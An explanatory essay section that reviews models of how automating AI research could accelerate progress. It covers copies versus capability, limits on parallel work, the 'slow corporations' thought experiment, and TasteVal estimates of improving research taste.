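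Cunningham and colleagues assume that more copies can always make up for lower ability, and they estimate how many copies that takes. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The older data they use imply that one extra ECI point is worth about 16 to 35% more copies. The 16-point improvement from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8 would then be worth as much as having 11 to 120 times as many copies. A thousandfold increase in copies would be worth a gain of 23 to 46 points. If a thousand copies of a weaker model can't do what a better model does, these figures understate the value of the better model.

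They also calculate how much each improvement must raise research productivity for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. Software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so the returns to research are about 1. A 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 ECI points. Each point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15% (1/6.5).

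Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude had made them four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points, that is about 9% per point, well below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but they also expect the gain per point to be rising. An average that starts in early 2025, when AI gave engineers little measurable help, may understate the gain from the latest point. The threshold is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing much faster than threefold a year, the returns to research are lower and the threshold is higher.

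### A ceiling on parallel work

Trammell objects that a fixed λ puts no limit on the pace of progress, and he includes a limit in his own model. There, effective research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or "parallelization technology", his term for the means of dividing, coordinating and recombining their work. If current tools allow at most 10,000 agents to work productively on a problem, a million agents would achieve no more than 10,000 would. The standard equation with λ = 0.7 would predict a 25-fold speed-up from the same increase.

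Research can raise the ceiling. Trammell's example is Anthropic's agent teams, which let one project use more computing power productively. Switching from people to AI may raise the ceiling a lot at once, because new copies can start with all the relevant knowledge, without years of training, and can share their code and records. But raising it further is also a research problem, with the same limits on parallel work as any other.

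What happens after AI takes over research then depends on how quickly these tools improve:

- If they improve at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the ceiling never matters and the standard model's prediction holds.
- If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than technology as a whole, progress still accelerates, though less sharply.
- If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate won't keep rising.

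Estimates of r from past data don't show which of these will happen. Trammell thinks the tools have usually kept up with the number of researchers, so the ceiling would have had little effect on those data. This is still an accumulation model, but one in which connections between researchers can be scarcer than the researchers themselves.

Trammell proposes measuring the ceiling by giving increasingly large groups of agents a well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. This would help separate the effects of crowding from those of ideas getting harder to find, which are mixed together in historical data. Experimenters could find the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work or get in the way, then improve the coordination tools and see how much that size changes. Existing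 trials have found sizes at which teams stop improving, but few have tested how much improving the tools would help.

### Slow companies and fast ones

Some forecasts start from intuition rather than an estimate of λ. Chan and colleagues argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers or they worked at a tenth of the speed, so it should speed up a great deal with more and faster researchers. The "slow corporations" thought experiment similarly compares a normal AI company with one that has fewer, much slower staff, and with an automated one that has 50 times as many workers, each more able and 50 times as fast. Anyone who expects the slow company to fall far behind has some reason to expect the automated one to pull far ahead.

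Losing nine-tenths of the researchers mirrors having ten times as many only if λ is the same at every size. It may not be if, for example, a company already employs as many people as it can usefully coordinate. Ten times as many would then add nothing, but losing nine-tenths could still do serious damage.

Most of the replies were about serial depth and repeated work. One objection was that a thousand AI research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times each. The response was that speed matters more than the number of workers. Even at a λ of 0.4, having 50 times as many workers is worth about as much as making the original staff five times as fast (50^0.4). The automated company's workers also think 50 times as fast.

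But experiments would still take as long as before. If each round of research takes ten hours of thought and ten hours of computing, thinking 50 times as fast cuts the round from 20 hours to 10.2, which makes research almost twice as fast. Researchers could gain more by redesigning their work around shorter experiments. The disagreement is largely about how often they can do so. One critic who pointed out these limits still thought a tenfold speed-up was more likely than a twentyfold one.

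The thought experiment is compatible with both models of discovery because the automated company has more workers, better ones and faster ones all at once. Its advantage could come from the better workers under the individual-insight model, or from the larger number under the accumulation model.

### Acceleration through research taste

Better research taste could speed up AI research without more copies running. The AI Futures Model, built by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, forecasts AI progress. According to Jaffe and Sherburn, how fast progress goes in the model once AI can do all the coding depends heavily on how quickly taste improves with effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. Systems with better taste choose more useful experiments, which lead to better software and then to systems with even better taste. If this process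 alone makes each doubling of AI's contribution to research come sooner than the last, the forecasters call it a taste-only singularity.

This assumes something close to the individual-insight model, with two differences. The exceptional ability keeps improving, and every copy has it.

Kokotajlo's own settings from August 2026 have taste doubling about every 8 ECI points, and 51% of the simulations using them produced a taste-only singularity. In TasteVal, the trial in which models designed experiments for another agent to run, Jaffe and Sherburn found that taste had doubled every 4.6 points since December 2025. At that rate, an 8-point improvement would multiply taste by 3.3 rather than 2. When they put their figure into the model, the share of simulations with a taste-only singularity rose to 88%. The median date for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, moved from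 mid-2030 to late 2028, and the chance of it arriving before 2030 rose from 46% to 69%.

Jaffe and Sherburn describe this as a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast. Their 95% confidence interval for the doubling runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points, which includes the value of about 8 that Kokotajlo was already using. The calculation also assumes that skills TasteVal didn't test, such as choosing which problems are worth solving, improve equally fast.

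Two of their other results bear on whether the skill will carry over to real AI research. None of the 540 final AI submissions they examined contained a major component new to the research literature. The human experts' submissions didn't either, which suggests that the tasks gave little reason to invent one. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. This suggests that models are considerably less efficient without a clear score, but it gives no sign that they are improving more slowly. The forecast depends mainly on the rate of improvement, so the lower level weakens it less than one might expect.

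Better taste would also make it easier to reach the threshold for self-sustaining progress that Cunningham and colleagues calculated, because a company would learn more from each hour of experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that improvements in taste alone raise the value of experimental computing by about 15% per ECI point. In a fully automated laboratory, that gain would be enough for self-sustaining progress over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the value of more capable AI researchers. If a third of research spending still goes to people, the gain would be enough only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.
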